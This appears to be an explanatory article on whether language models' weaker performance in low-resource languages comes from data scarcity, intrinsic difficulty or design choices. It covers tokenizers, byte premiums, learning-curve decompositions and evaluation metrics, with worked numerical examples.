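# Separating data quantity from intrinsic difficulty when explaining how models represent underrepresented groups

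## Two explanations for why a group is poorly represented

Large language models serve some communities better than others. They learn mainly from text, much of it from the web, and most of that text is in a few languages, especially English. A group is underrepresented when its language, dialect, culture or values make up only a small share of what a model learns from. Its members may get less accurate answers, clumsier writing, or a distorted picture of what people like them believe. Researchers have documented many such gaps but still disagree about their cause.

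Yoruba, one of the main languages of Nigeria, is a good current example. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a reference page for developers who use Claude models, lists scores on a general-knowledge exam in 15 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1% in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model, nearly matches its English score in Yoruba, at 98.5%. Older models scored far lower in Yoruba, between 52.7% and 80.3% in an earlier version of the page, though on a different translated exam.

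Other developers' models show a similar trend. On *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation and grammar, the average translation score for languages with little digital text rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive model releases, while well-resourced languages went from 0.82 to 0.85. Such gains do not show why the gap existed, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in data, size and training methods all at once.

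Models may handle Yoruba worse than English simply because they were trained on far less Yoruba text, in which case more of it would close the gap. Alternatively, some of the gap might persist even if the web held as much Yoruba as English, because of a property of the language or a choice the model's builders made with other languages in mind. Both explanations can apply at once, and then the practical question is how much of the gap each one explains.

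### How a language model learns from text

During *pretraining*, one stage of building a model, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Much of this text comes from crawls of the web. Common Crawl, an organisation that provides such crawls for free, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. For *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) followed common practice when they assembled a training mixture of 31 languages, mathematics and code. The mixture was 36.9% English and about 0.07% Tamil, which tens of millions of people speak.

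Before the model processes text, a *tokenizer* splits it into units called *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Builders usually derive the list of possible tokens from sequences that occur often in a sample of text, and fix it before pretraining starts. A common English word therefore tends to be one token, while a word from a language that was rare in the sample may be split into five or six.

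The usual yardstick for pretraining is *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position $i$. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Since the average runs over tokens, the figure depends on how the tokenizer cut the text as well as on how well the model predicts it.

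As a model processes text, it turns each word, sentence or concept into long lists of numbers, called *internal representations*. Similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so researchers can check whether the model encodes a Yoruba word, for example, in much the same way as its English translation.

After pretraining comes *post-training*, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits post-training with a growing share of recent improvements, though it uses the term broadly to include extra computing while the model answers. Post-training often uses a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer they will prefer. Its scores then guide the main model's training. A model that has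 gone through post-training is called an *aligned model*. Post-training also adds new data, the human judgments, and a group can be a small minority there too.

### Scarcity, intrinsic difficulty and design artefacts

The *scarcity effect* is the part of a gap that disappears when both groups have the same effective amount of data. Hausa and Fon, two West African languages, seem to be an example. Hausa has about 80 million speakers and news services from the BBC and Voice of America, while Fon has about 2 million speakers and hardly any presence on the web. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model, for 150 texts in each language. An automatic language identifier recognised every Hausa text as Hausa but only 53% of the Fon texts as Fon. Adjovi and colleagues think training data is the likely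 reason, but they acknowledge that they cannot test this because OpenAI does not disclose how much text it used in each language.

*Intrinsic difficulty* is the extra error that a given kind of learner makes because of the language or content itself, once data, encoding and measurement are equal. The usually proposed cause is complex word structure. A Georgian verb can take around 200 forms, so a model sees each form less often than it would see an English one in the same amount of text, and many verbs are irregular, so the model can't rely on a general rule. Whether this makes a language hard for models is contested. An earlier study linked complex word structure to worse prediction in European languages, but Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), some of whom had worked on that study, could not repeat the finding on Bible translations in 69 languages in *What Kind of Language Is Hard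 to Language-Model?*. Simpler statistics, such as the number of distinct words in the text, predicted difficulty better.

A *design artefact* is a gap caused by a builder's choice. Dixit and Dixit (2026), in *The Script Tax*, compared two ways of writing the same content, using two older multilingual models. One spelling used 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word and the other 6.73 to 6.85, and the models processed the more fragmented spelling about 16 times more slowly. Grammar and meaning cannot explain these differences, since both versions shared them. The models also predicted the fragmented spelling worse, by 19.7% and 47.1% per character, but this result is harder to interpret because the models may have had less text in that spelling to learn from, and because converting text from one spelling to the other and back produced a character error rate of 31%.

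Intrinsic difficulty and design artefacts together make up the *structural effect*, the part of a gap that remains when the amounts of data are equal. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature and concluded that intrinsic difficulty rarely causes these gaps, because they often shrink once researchers equalise word segmentation, encoding and data exposure. But they count data exposure as a design choice, so it is unclear how much of the shrinkage comes from data alone, and the gaps that shrink may not close completely.

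### The question as a counterfactual

To separate scarcity from structure, one has to ask what the gap would be if the small group had as much effective data as the majority. Write $E_g(D)$ for a model's error on group $g$ after training on an amount $D$ of that group's data, with $s$ for the small group and $m$ for the majority. Then

$$E_s(D_s) - E_m(D_m) = \underbrace{[E_s(D_s) - E_s(D_m)]}_{\text{scarcity effect}} + \underbrace{[E_s(D_m) - E_m(D_m)]}_{\text{structural effect}}$$

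Suppose a model gets 30% of questions wrong in the small language and 10% in the large one. If error in the small language would fall to 14% with as much data as the large one has, then scarcity accounts for 16 points of the 20-point gap and structure for 4. Researchers can measure the 30% and the 10% directly, but they can't measure the 14% for a language like Fon, because there is far less text in Fon than in English.

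*Effective data* means the amount of content, not the number of bytes or tokens needed to write it. Meister and colleagues report that the same sentences average 124 bytes in Chinese and 356 in Bengali. A tokenizer can also reduce effective data. When Meister and colleagues built tokenizers without any text from a given language, that language usually broke into more tokens, so a fixed token budget covered less of its text, about 18% less in the median case. This loss counts as scarcity in the equation above, even though it results from a choice by the tokenizer's builder and could be fixed with a better tokenizer.

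### Why a correlation with web data cannot settle the matter

The easiest way to look for a scarcity effect is to rank languages by how much web text they have and check whether accuracy rises with it. It usually does. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers 14 African languages, models do best in Swahili, which has the most data, and poorly in Wolof, which has little. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) found that accuracy on a grammar test rises with each tier of web data.

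da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, made a more careful comparison. They kept the question and the correct answer in English and changed only the language of the article that a model had to read. On a scale from 0 to 1, five recent models averaged 0.456 with English articles and 0.104 less with Fon ones. Gaps tended to be wider for languages with fewer digital resources, with a rank correlation of −0.59 across 16 languages. Swahili was an exception and came out ahead of Portuguese. Even with this much under control, da Silva and Eicher decline to call the link causal, and they are right to.

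Languages with little web text also tend to differ from English in other ways, most obviously in script. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Burmese, Khmer and Lao get the lowest scores in question answering and summarisation, and all three have both scarce data and a non-Latin script. Google's Gemma 3, one of the models tested, also does badly on Ilocano, a Philippine language written in the Latin alphabet. This suggests that scarce data is responsible, but one language is not enough evidence to show it.

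Meister and colleagues tried to separate the effects of script and data statistically. They looked at how strongly the choice of tokenizer affected each of their 31 languages. Whether a language used a non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation, and its share of the training data explained 8%. But the data share became a significant predictor when they left out Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words. They concluded that 31 languages were too few to isolate the effect of script.

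Word structure raises a similar problem. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to be less accurate in African languages that needed more tokens per word. The slope was negative in all 50 combinations of model and exam subject, but only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. da Silva and Eicher found no conclusive link in their own set of languages. Even a firm correlation would not identify the cause, because tokens per word depends on word structure, script and how much of the language the tokenizer's builders included in their sample.

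The quality of texts and tests varies too. The lowest tier in Chen and Jumelet's data includes Gothic, an extinct language that survives mainly in a Bible translation, so a model's poor performance on it may reflect a lack of varied text as much as a lack of text. Many test questions for small languages are translations, and a poor translation can lower a score regardless of the model's ability in the language. In the comparison of Hausa and Fon, the language identifier may have been weaker on Fon. The data counts are also usually estimates. Chen and Jumelet relied on public web statistics because no developer had released the training data of the models they tested.

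Confounding can also hide part of a scarcity effect. idw's *How languages make compromises* (2025), a research news release, describes a study in which researchers at the Leibniz Institute for the German Language trained models on texts in over 2,000 languages. Larger communities tended to use languages that were harder for the models. If that holds generally, widely spoken languages have more data but are also harder to model, so a simple correlation between data quantity and performance understates how much the data helps.

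### What turns on the answer

If scarcity explains most of a gap, it makes sense to collect, digitise or commission more text. If a design artefact explains it, developers should change the tokenizer, the architecture or the way they measure success, and spending on text will help less than funders hope. If the small language is intrinsically harder to model, it may need a different architecture, or more data than the majority language has.

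Acting on the wrong explanation can do harm. Meister and colleagues built one tokenizer in which the languages with the least training text received the largest shares of the tokenizer's sample. Tamil received the largest share, and its prediction error rose more than that of any other language. The rise was about half as large when the model's training text contained no repeats. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn how to use the added tokens. If they are right, the larger share of the tokenizer's sample could not help Tamil without more training text.

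The training objective itself may cause a model to represent a group's values poorly. Suppose 90% of the people who compare two answers prefer one and 10% prefer the other. A reward model that gives each answer a single score will rank the majority's choice higher, and collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions will only make that ranking more certain. Fixing this requires a different rule for combining preferences.

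None of this ranks languages or their speakers, because difficulty depends on the learner. Shani and colleagues point out that children reliably acquire whatever language surrounds them. Some constructions come earlier in one language than in another, but no universal ranking of languages by difficulty emerges. A text-based model has no sounds or shared situations to learn from, so the writing system matters far more to it than to a child learning to speak. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) distinguishes how well a model learns a language's statistics from how humans learn the language, and leaves open whether models can learn all languages equally well. A language that is hard for a model is also not a worse tool for its speakers. According to idw, the languages that were harder for models in the Leibniz study needed fewer symbols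 to convey the same message.

### Four research designs

Researchers have four main ways to estimate the missing number in the equation or avoid needing it. With synthetic languages, they copy or alter a language so that they can change the amount of data while the structure stays the same, or vice versa. In matched-data training, they train models on equal amounts of real text for each group, or vary one group's amount alone. Natural experiments use existing cases where quantity varies while structure stays nearly fixed, such as two closely related languages with very unequal amounts of text, or the reverse. Tracing to training text means searching a model's training documents for a particular fact or custom and comparing how often it appears with how accurately the model describes it.

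## How theory splits a gap into data and structure

To use any of these designs, researchers need a theory of how error depends on data. In statistical learning theory, error has several components, and only some of them shrink as the training set grows. Most work applying this idea to groups of people studies classifiers, which sort cases into categories, rather than language models. The same reasoning applies to language models, although the numerical results may differ.

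### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. To see what these mean, imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, given the information it has about each case. *Bias* is the error that arises because the typical prediction across all these runs differs from the best possible one. *Variance* is the error that arises because single runs differ from the typical one. With $N$, $B$ and $V$ for these components, and $s$ and $m$ again for the small group and the majority, the gap is

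$$E_s - E_m = (N_s - N_m) + (B_s - B_m) + (V_s - V_m)$$

For squared error, the total is the sum of the components. When an answer can only be right or wrong, Chen and colleagues have to weight the components, because variance sometimes reduces error. A model that usually gets a case wrong will occasionally get it right by luck.

When a model predicts the next word in Georgian, its errors come from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even a perfect model would make, because it could not always predict which word a writer will choose. Bias is error that more data would not remove, as when a model is too small to store the irregular verbs and gets some of them wrong however much Georgian it is trained on. Variance is error that depends on which sentences are in the training text. If a verb form occurs only three times, what the model learns about it depends on which three sentences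 contain it.

More data reduces variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if the model gets better features, meaning more information about each case. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same error on both using the same features, unless it does worse than it could on at least one of them.

Variance corresponds roughly to the scarcity effect and the rest to the structural effect, but the match is not exact. Variance also depends on how diverse a group's examples are, so it can differ between groups with equal amounts of data. Noise depends on which inputs the builder gives the model, so part of it may result from design choices.

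Chen and colleagues trained models to predict a book review's star rating from its text. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for these reviews and 0.224 for reviews of men's books. Adding reviews in the same proportions lowered both errors but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues then held the reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. This test used a simpler kind of model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others, but it suggests that scarcity could explain the entire gap.

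Collecting more data does not always reduce error. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the sample, even though 71% of the sample was White. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and larger training sets seemed unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

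Their analysis assumes that the labels are correct and that new examples resemble the old ones. Neither assumption is safe for a small language, whose next million words may come from a different kind of source, such as a Bible translation. The components are also hard to measure. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are defined relative to the best possible predictor, which, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, is usually unknown. Comparing two models on the same data avoids part of this problem because the noise cancels out. Researchers can then tell whether a new architecture narrows the difference in bias without knowing how much noise there is.

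### Learning curves

A *learning curve* plots error against the amount of training data. For many algorithms it approximately follows a power law once the training set is large enough:

$$\text{error}(n) = \text{floor} + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, including noise and any bias that more data cannot remove. The other term is the error that shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as much data halves it.

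Chen and colleagues let the floor, $A$ and $\alpha$ each vary by group. They fitted these curves to a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied that a gap of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data.

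Suppose a majority group has a floor of 0.10, $A = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10,000 examples. Its error is $0.10 + 2/100 = 0.12$. A minority group with 400 examples has an error of 0.20. The minority may follow the same curve as the majority but have less data, since $0.10 + 2/20 = 0.20$. Or it may have a higher floor of 0.14 and a smaller $A$ of 1.2, since $0.14 + 1.2/20 = 0.20$. With 10,000 examples, the minority's error would fall to 0.12 on the shared curve but only to 0.152 on the curve with the higher floor.

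Retraining on a subset of the minority's examples can distinguish these possibilities, which a single measurement cannot do. With 100 of the 400 examples, the error would be 0.30 on the shared curve and 0.26 on the other.

The curves cross at 400 examples. The minority's content is easier to learn below that point, and the majority's is easier above it. So a comparison at equal data can favour either group, depending on how much data both have. Chen and colleagues show that two power-law curves can cross up to twice. A high floor can also plausibly go with fast learning. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted separate curves for seven programming languages using 420 models, and Python had both the highest floor and the largest exponents.

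### Why the order of comparison matters

Suppose the minority does have the higher floor. Its error is 0.08 above the majority's. How much of that is due to scarcity? The answer depends on these four numbers:

| | 400 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minority's curve | 0.20 | 0.152 |
| Majority's curve | 0.20 | 0.12 |

One method equalises the data first, giving the minority 10,000 examples but keeping its own curve. Error falls from 0.20 to 0.152, so scarcity accounts for 0.048 of the gap and structure for the remaining 0.032. The other method equalises structure first, giving the minority the majority's curve while it still has 400 examples. Error doesn't change, because both curves are at 0.20 with 400 examples. Extra data then lowers the error to 0.12, so scarcity accounts for the entire gap of 0.08.

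Both calculations are valid. Equalising data first suits a funder who can pay for text but cannot change the model, while equalising structure first suits a developer who plans to fix the tokenizer and wants to know how much adding text would help afterwards. The earlier equation for the scarcity effect equalises data first, so by that definition scarcity explains 60% of this gap.

The choice also affects experiments. Cutting the majority's data to 400 examples is much easier than finding 9,600 more for the minority. In this case the cut would eliminate the gap, and a researcher might conclude that structure plays no part, even though the gap would be 0.032 with 10,000 examples each.

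Economists face the same problem when they split a pay gap into a part due to workers' characteristics, such as education, and a part due to how the labour market rewards them. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) traces the disagreement between the two orders to an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing both factors together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. In the example, the interaction has a magnitude of 0.032, which equals the difference between the two estimates of scarcity.

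*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. It also describes an alternative using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. With two factors, this means averaging the results from both orders, which attributes 0.064 of the gap to scarcity and 0.016 to structure. The average does not depend on the order, but the funder still cannot learn from it what more text would achieve. Depending on the method, 60%, 80% or 100% of the same gap is "due to data", so a single percentage has no definite meaning unless its author states the comparison used.

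### How much data each group should supply

The curves so far treat each group as if a model learned about it in isolation, whereas most models learn from everyone's data at once. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, allow for this with a formula for the error on group $g$:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group, $n$ is the total from all groups, and $\delta_g$ is the floor. Data from any group is as useful as the group's own if $\sigma_g$ is zero, while only the group's own data helps if $\tau_g$ is zero.

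Suppose a builder can collect a fixed number of examples and wants the lowest average error across the population. Rolf and colleagues show that each group's share of the data should then be proportional to $(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. With two groups, equal $\sigma_g$ and $p = 0.5$, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data, because an extra example reduces error more when a group has little data. Over-representing a minority can therefore minimize average error, even if equality between groups is not a goal. The floor does not appear in the rule because no amount of data can lower it.

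The result assumes that groups do not overlap, that the test is equally meaningful for all of them, that the exponents $p$ and $q$ are the same for every group, and that adding data from other groups never worsens results for a group. The last two assumptions often failed in Rolf and colleagues' experiments. The exponents differed between groups in all five datasets. In a collection of 16,965 skin lesion images, the researchers removed the largest source, whose 7,401 images all showed benign lesions. On images from the other sources, a standard measure of how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones then rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

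Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They took partly trained models and trained them further on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the new data contained only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new data included none of them. Groups that had been rare in the earlier training did not reliably gain more from a larger share, and neither did groups on which the model initially performed poorly.

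Alloula and colleagues suggest that a group needs its own data when the model's internal representations of it are clearly separate from those of other groups. They prove a version of this for binary classifiers in which only the last layer is trained. Such classifiers differ greatly from language models in pretraining, but the result is a reason not to infer a scarcity effect just because a group is rare and the model performs poorly on it.

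### Unequal error with equal numbers

Even perfectly balanced data can produce unequal error between groups. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Each group is a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space, and the clouds can differ in spread. Each group has its own linear rule that gives every point one of two labels. A single linear classifier learns from both groups together. The solution applies when the numbers of examples and dimensions are both very large. It relies on a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with the solution.

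When the groups are equally large, the classifier can be less accurate on the one that is more spread out. A tightly clustered group can have the higher accuracy even with only 10% of the data. If something similar holds for language, a dialect with many competing spellings would need more text than one with settled spelling, even if both had the same grammar.

The labelling rules also matter. If they differ between the groups, no linear classifier can be right about both, and it will lean towards the larger group's rule. Equal group sizes can even out the errors but cannot remove them, because the errors come from bias. Single-score reward models have a similar problem, as the earlier example of a 90% majority showed.

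When the rules for two groups are similar, training a separate classifier for each tends to hurt the smaller group, because it loses what the classifier could have learned from the larger one. As a compromise, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose training a classifier for each group with a penalty that keeps the two from differing too much. This worked well in their model, which leaves out most of the structure of real data. They report only preliminary results on photographs of faces.

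### Why extrapolated curves are unreliable

For a small language, researchers can measure only the beginning of the learning curve and have to extrapolate the rest. Suppose the minority's true curve is the shared one, $0.10 + 2n^{-0.5}$, and a researcher measures error with 100, 200 and 400 examples, where the true values are 0.30, 0.241 and 0.20. A curve with no floor, $1.154\,n^{-0.2925}$, also passes through 0.30 and 0.20, and between those points it differs from the true curve by less than 0.004. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.013, so the researcher could not tell the curves apart. But at 10,000 examples, the true curve gives an error of 0.12 and the curve with no floor gives 0.078.

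This happens in practice too. For the book reviews, Chen and colleagues fitted floors of 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, and took this as a sign that noise did not differ between the two. But floors so close to zero would mean that a review's text almost completely determines its rating, which is hard to believe.

Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot study with 2,500 reviews from each of two genres and used the fitted curves to recommend a mix for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten random draws of the pilot data, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

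Leaving the floor out of the formula does not help, because the fitted exponent depends on it. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves for how error falls with model size in one family of language models, omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. A power law may also be the wrong shape for the curve. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, reports that error rises with more data, or falls unevenly, more often than earlier work concluded.

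The same problem affects curves for human languages. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and fitted separate curves for six languages. The floor for English was 0.67 when both the tokenizer and the training text were English only, 0.83 with a multilingual tokenizer, and 0.00 when the training text was multilingual too. For Swahili it was 0.00 in all three cases. A floor of zero would mean that an ideal model could predict Swahili text with complete certainty, which is impossible for any human language. More likely, the Swahili models were still far from their floor, since the collection held 770 million tokens of Swahili and 2.8 trillion of English. Longpre and colleagues emphasise that the curves for single-language training are nearly parallel over the measured range, which is useful evidence that languages gain similarly from more data but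 little evidence of where the curves end.

With so little text, training soon has to repeat it. For Swahili, Longpre and colleagues could take few measurements before the repetition began. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text, and in their formula the effective data from $U$ unique tokens cannot exceed $U(1 + 1/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is a fitted constant.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent of the learning curve from measurable statistics of the text, without fitting any parameters to the curve. If this works for small languages, researchers could depend less on extrapolation because they would no longer need to fit the exponent, though they would still need to estimate the floor.

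Transfer between languages is another difficulty, because a model that reads Portuguese also learns something about Spanish, so its error in Spanish depends on more than the amount of Spanish text. In Longpre and colleagues' tests of multilingual training, a curve that counted only the target language's data had an $R^2$ of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the largest models, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Counting data from other languages as well raised the overall $R^2$ to 0.98. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also bases its curves on transfer and reports an $R^2$ between 0.985 and 0.998 across additional languages.

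Accurately predicting how much one language helps a model learn another does not settle whether to classify that help as data or structure. Spanish benefits from Portuguese partly because the languages are alike, which is structure, and partly because there is a lot of Portuguese text, which is data. Longpre and colleagues found that languages with the same script helped each other more, or interfered less, than languages with different scripts. A language with its own script may therefore look intrinsically difficult when the model only lacks text from a well-resourced relative.

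Limited model capacity can have the same effect. With $M$ for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, a fuller version of the learning curve is

$$\text{error} = E_\infty + C\,M^{-\beta} + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

A researcher who varies only the data, at a single model size, will fit a floor of $E_\infty + C\,M^{-\beta}$. The second term depends on model size and tends to grow as more languages share the same parameters. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages, with no loss in any of them, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. When many languages share a model, a small language may therefore stop improving at an error well above what a larger model could reach with the same text.

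## Measuring languages on a common scale

To compare the learning curves of two languages, researchers must measure data and error in units that mean the same thing in both. Bytes and tokens do not, because the same content can take several times as many bytes or tokens in one language as in another.

### From bytes to effective data

Most text on the web is encoded in UTF-8, which represents each character with one to four bytes. Shani and colleagues explain that an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a single visible symbol may combine a consonant with several marks, and each of these characters takes three bytes.

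The *byte premium* of a language is the number of bytes it needs to express some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, calculated it for 1,155 languages from translated texts. Dividing by the premium converts a file size into effective data:

$$\text{effective data} = \frac{\text{bytes of text}}{\text{byte premium}}$$

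Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so 1,000 megabytes of Georgian hold about as much content as 1,000 / 4.34 ≈ 230 megabytes of English. Training a model on a gigabyte of each would give it more than four times as much content in English as in Georgian.

The premium is the product of two ratios:

$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes per character}}{\text{bytes per character in English}} \times \frac{\text{characters needed}}{\text{characters needed in English}}$$

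Each Chinese character takes three bytes, but a text needs far fewer characters, so the two effects nearly cancel out. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) puts the premium for Chinese at 0.93.

Premiums are imprecise estimates. Arnett, Chang and Bergen report a premium of 5.10 for Burmese, while Petrov and colleagues found 3.51 using a different set of translations. A gigabyte of Burmese is therefore equivalent to 196 megabytes of English by the first estimate and 285 by the second. Premiums from the larger collections of translations correlate closely with one another (above 0.9), so researchers can trust the ranking of languages more than any single figure.

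It is also uncertain how well the converted sizes reflect what a model learns from. They predicted performance across languages better than raw sizes did, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). An experiment with gzip, a common compression program, gives the conversion some indirect support. Compression reduced a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7, so many of the extra bytes were predictable and carried little information.

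### Why some languages need more tokens

A *token premium* is the same ratio counted in tokens. Petrov and colleagues measured it for the tokenizer that GPT-4 used in 2023. Portuguese came closest to English, with about 1.5 times as many tokens, while Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 15 times as many. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens, compared with one for the English word. Models that read bytes directly don't use a tokenizer, but the byte premium still applies to them, and for Shan it is 3.94.

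Newer tokenizers have reduced many of these premiums, though not all. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian language and script. These are some of their premiums for two OpenAI tokenizers and one from Sarvam, an Indian developer:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
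| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

The sentences were the same in every column, so the fall from 12.48 to 1.43 in Odia must come from the tokenizer's design. But the premium for Mizo, which uses the Latin alphabet, stayed between 1.78 and 2.06 on all nine tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues link this to the small amount of Mizo on the web, but did not check whether Mizo takes more letters to say the same thing.

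Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, did make that check for French. French translations of English news had 18% more characters than the originals. The French premium ranged from 1.31 to 1.58 across seven current tokenizers, and the part not explained by the extra characters came from each token covering fewer characters. Serval then trained tokenizers on a fixed amount of text and varied the share of French. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. If this holds for other languages, tokenizer builders could shrink many premiums by including a modest amount of text in each language.

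A low premium can be misleading because it is relative to the same tokenizer's count for English. The tokenizer of recent Claude models has a French premium of 1.45, in the middle of Serval's range, but it splits all text, including English, into small pieces. It turned the French news into 122,000 tokens, while the tokenizer of the French company Mistral turned it into 71,000. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, also points out that some tokenizers replace text in an unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token, which makes the count misleadingly low because the content is lost.

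Multilingual tokenizers are trained on unequal amounts of text in each language, so scarcity of data could explain all of these premiums. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, tested this by training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. When they compared languages using the same amount of text, number of possible tokens (the *vocabulary size*) and training method, token counts for the same content still varied widely.

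Part of the variation came from a rule, common to most tokenizers, that a token cannot cross a space. Languages that use more spaces for the same content therefore benefit less from long tokens. When the researchers dropped the rule, token counts fell and became more similar. Choosing a vocabulary size for each language also made the counts more similar, but enlarging every language's vocabulary did not. Because the amount of data was equal across languages, the variation that these changes removed, which was much of the total, came from tokenizer design. The remaining variation was related to how many characters a language needs and how many bytes each character takes. The researchers did not train language models with these tokenizers, so we don't know how much the changes would improve predictions.

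### Four ways to score a prediction

Error needs a common unit as well. The less probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, the more that token surprised it. Adding up the surprise over a whole sentence gives the *sentence-level NLL*, short for negative log-likelihood:

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The more common metrics divide this total by the length of the text. For a sentence with $N$ tokens, $c$ characters and $b$ bytes,

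$$\text{perplexity} = e^{S/N} \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{S}{c\,\ln 2} \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{S}{b\,\ln 2}$$

The factor $\ln 2$ converts the total into bits, and lower is better for all four. If two models read the same text in one language, $c$ and $b$ are the same for both, so bits per character and bits per byte compare the models fairly even when their tokenizers differ. Meister (2026) uses bits per byte for this purpose in *TokEval*. To compare tokenizers across languages, she recommends counting tokens per line of translated text instead, because each line has the same meaning in every language.

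Dividing a model's total surprise by text length can reverse the ranking of two languages. Suppose the total is 100 bits for a sentence in language A and 120 bits for its translation into language B. B can be written in two scripts. The total is 120 bits in both, but the second script takes more characters, bytes and tokens. If the text in that script is long enough, B will have fewer bits per character, byte or token than A despite its higher total.

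| | Total (bits) | Tokens | Characters | Bytes | Perplexity | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 32 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B, first script | 120 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 64 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B, second script | 120 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In the first script, B looks harder than A on every metric. In the second, it looks easier on all three that divide by length, although the model finds the sentence exactly as surprising as before. (With a real model, a change of script or tokenizer would probably also affect how well it learned the language, so the total would change too.)

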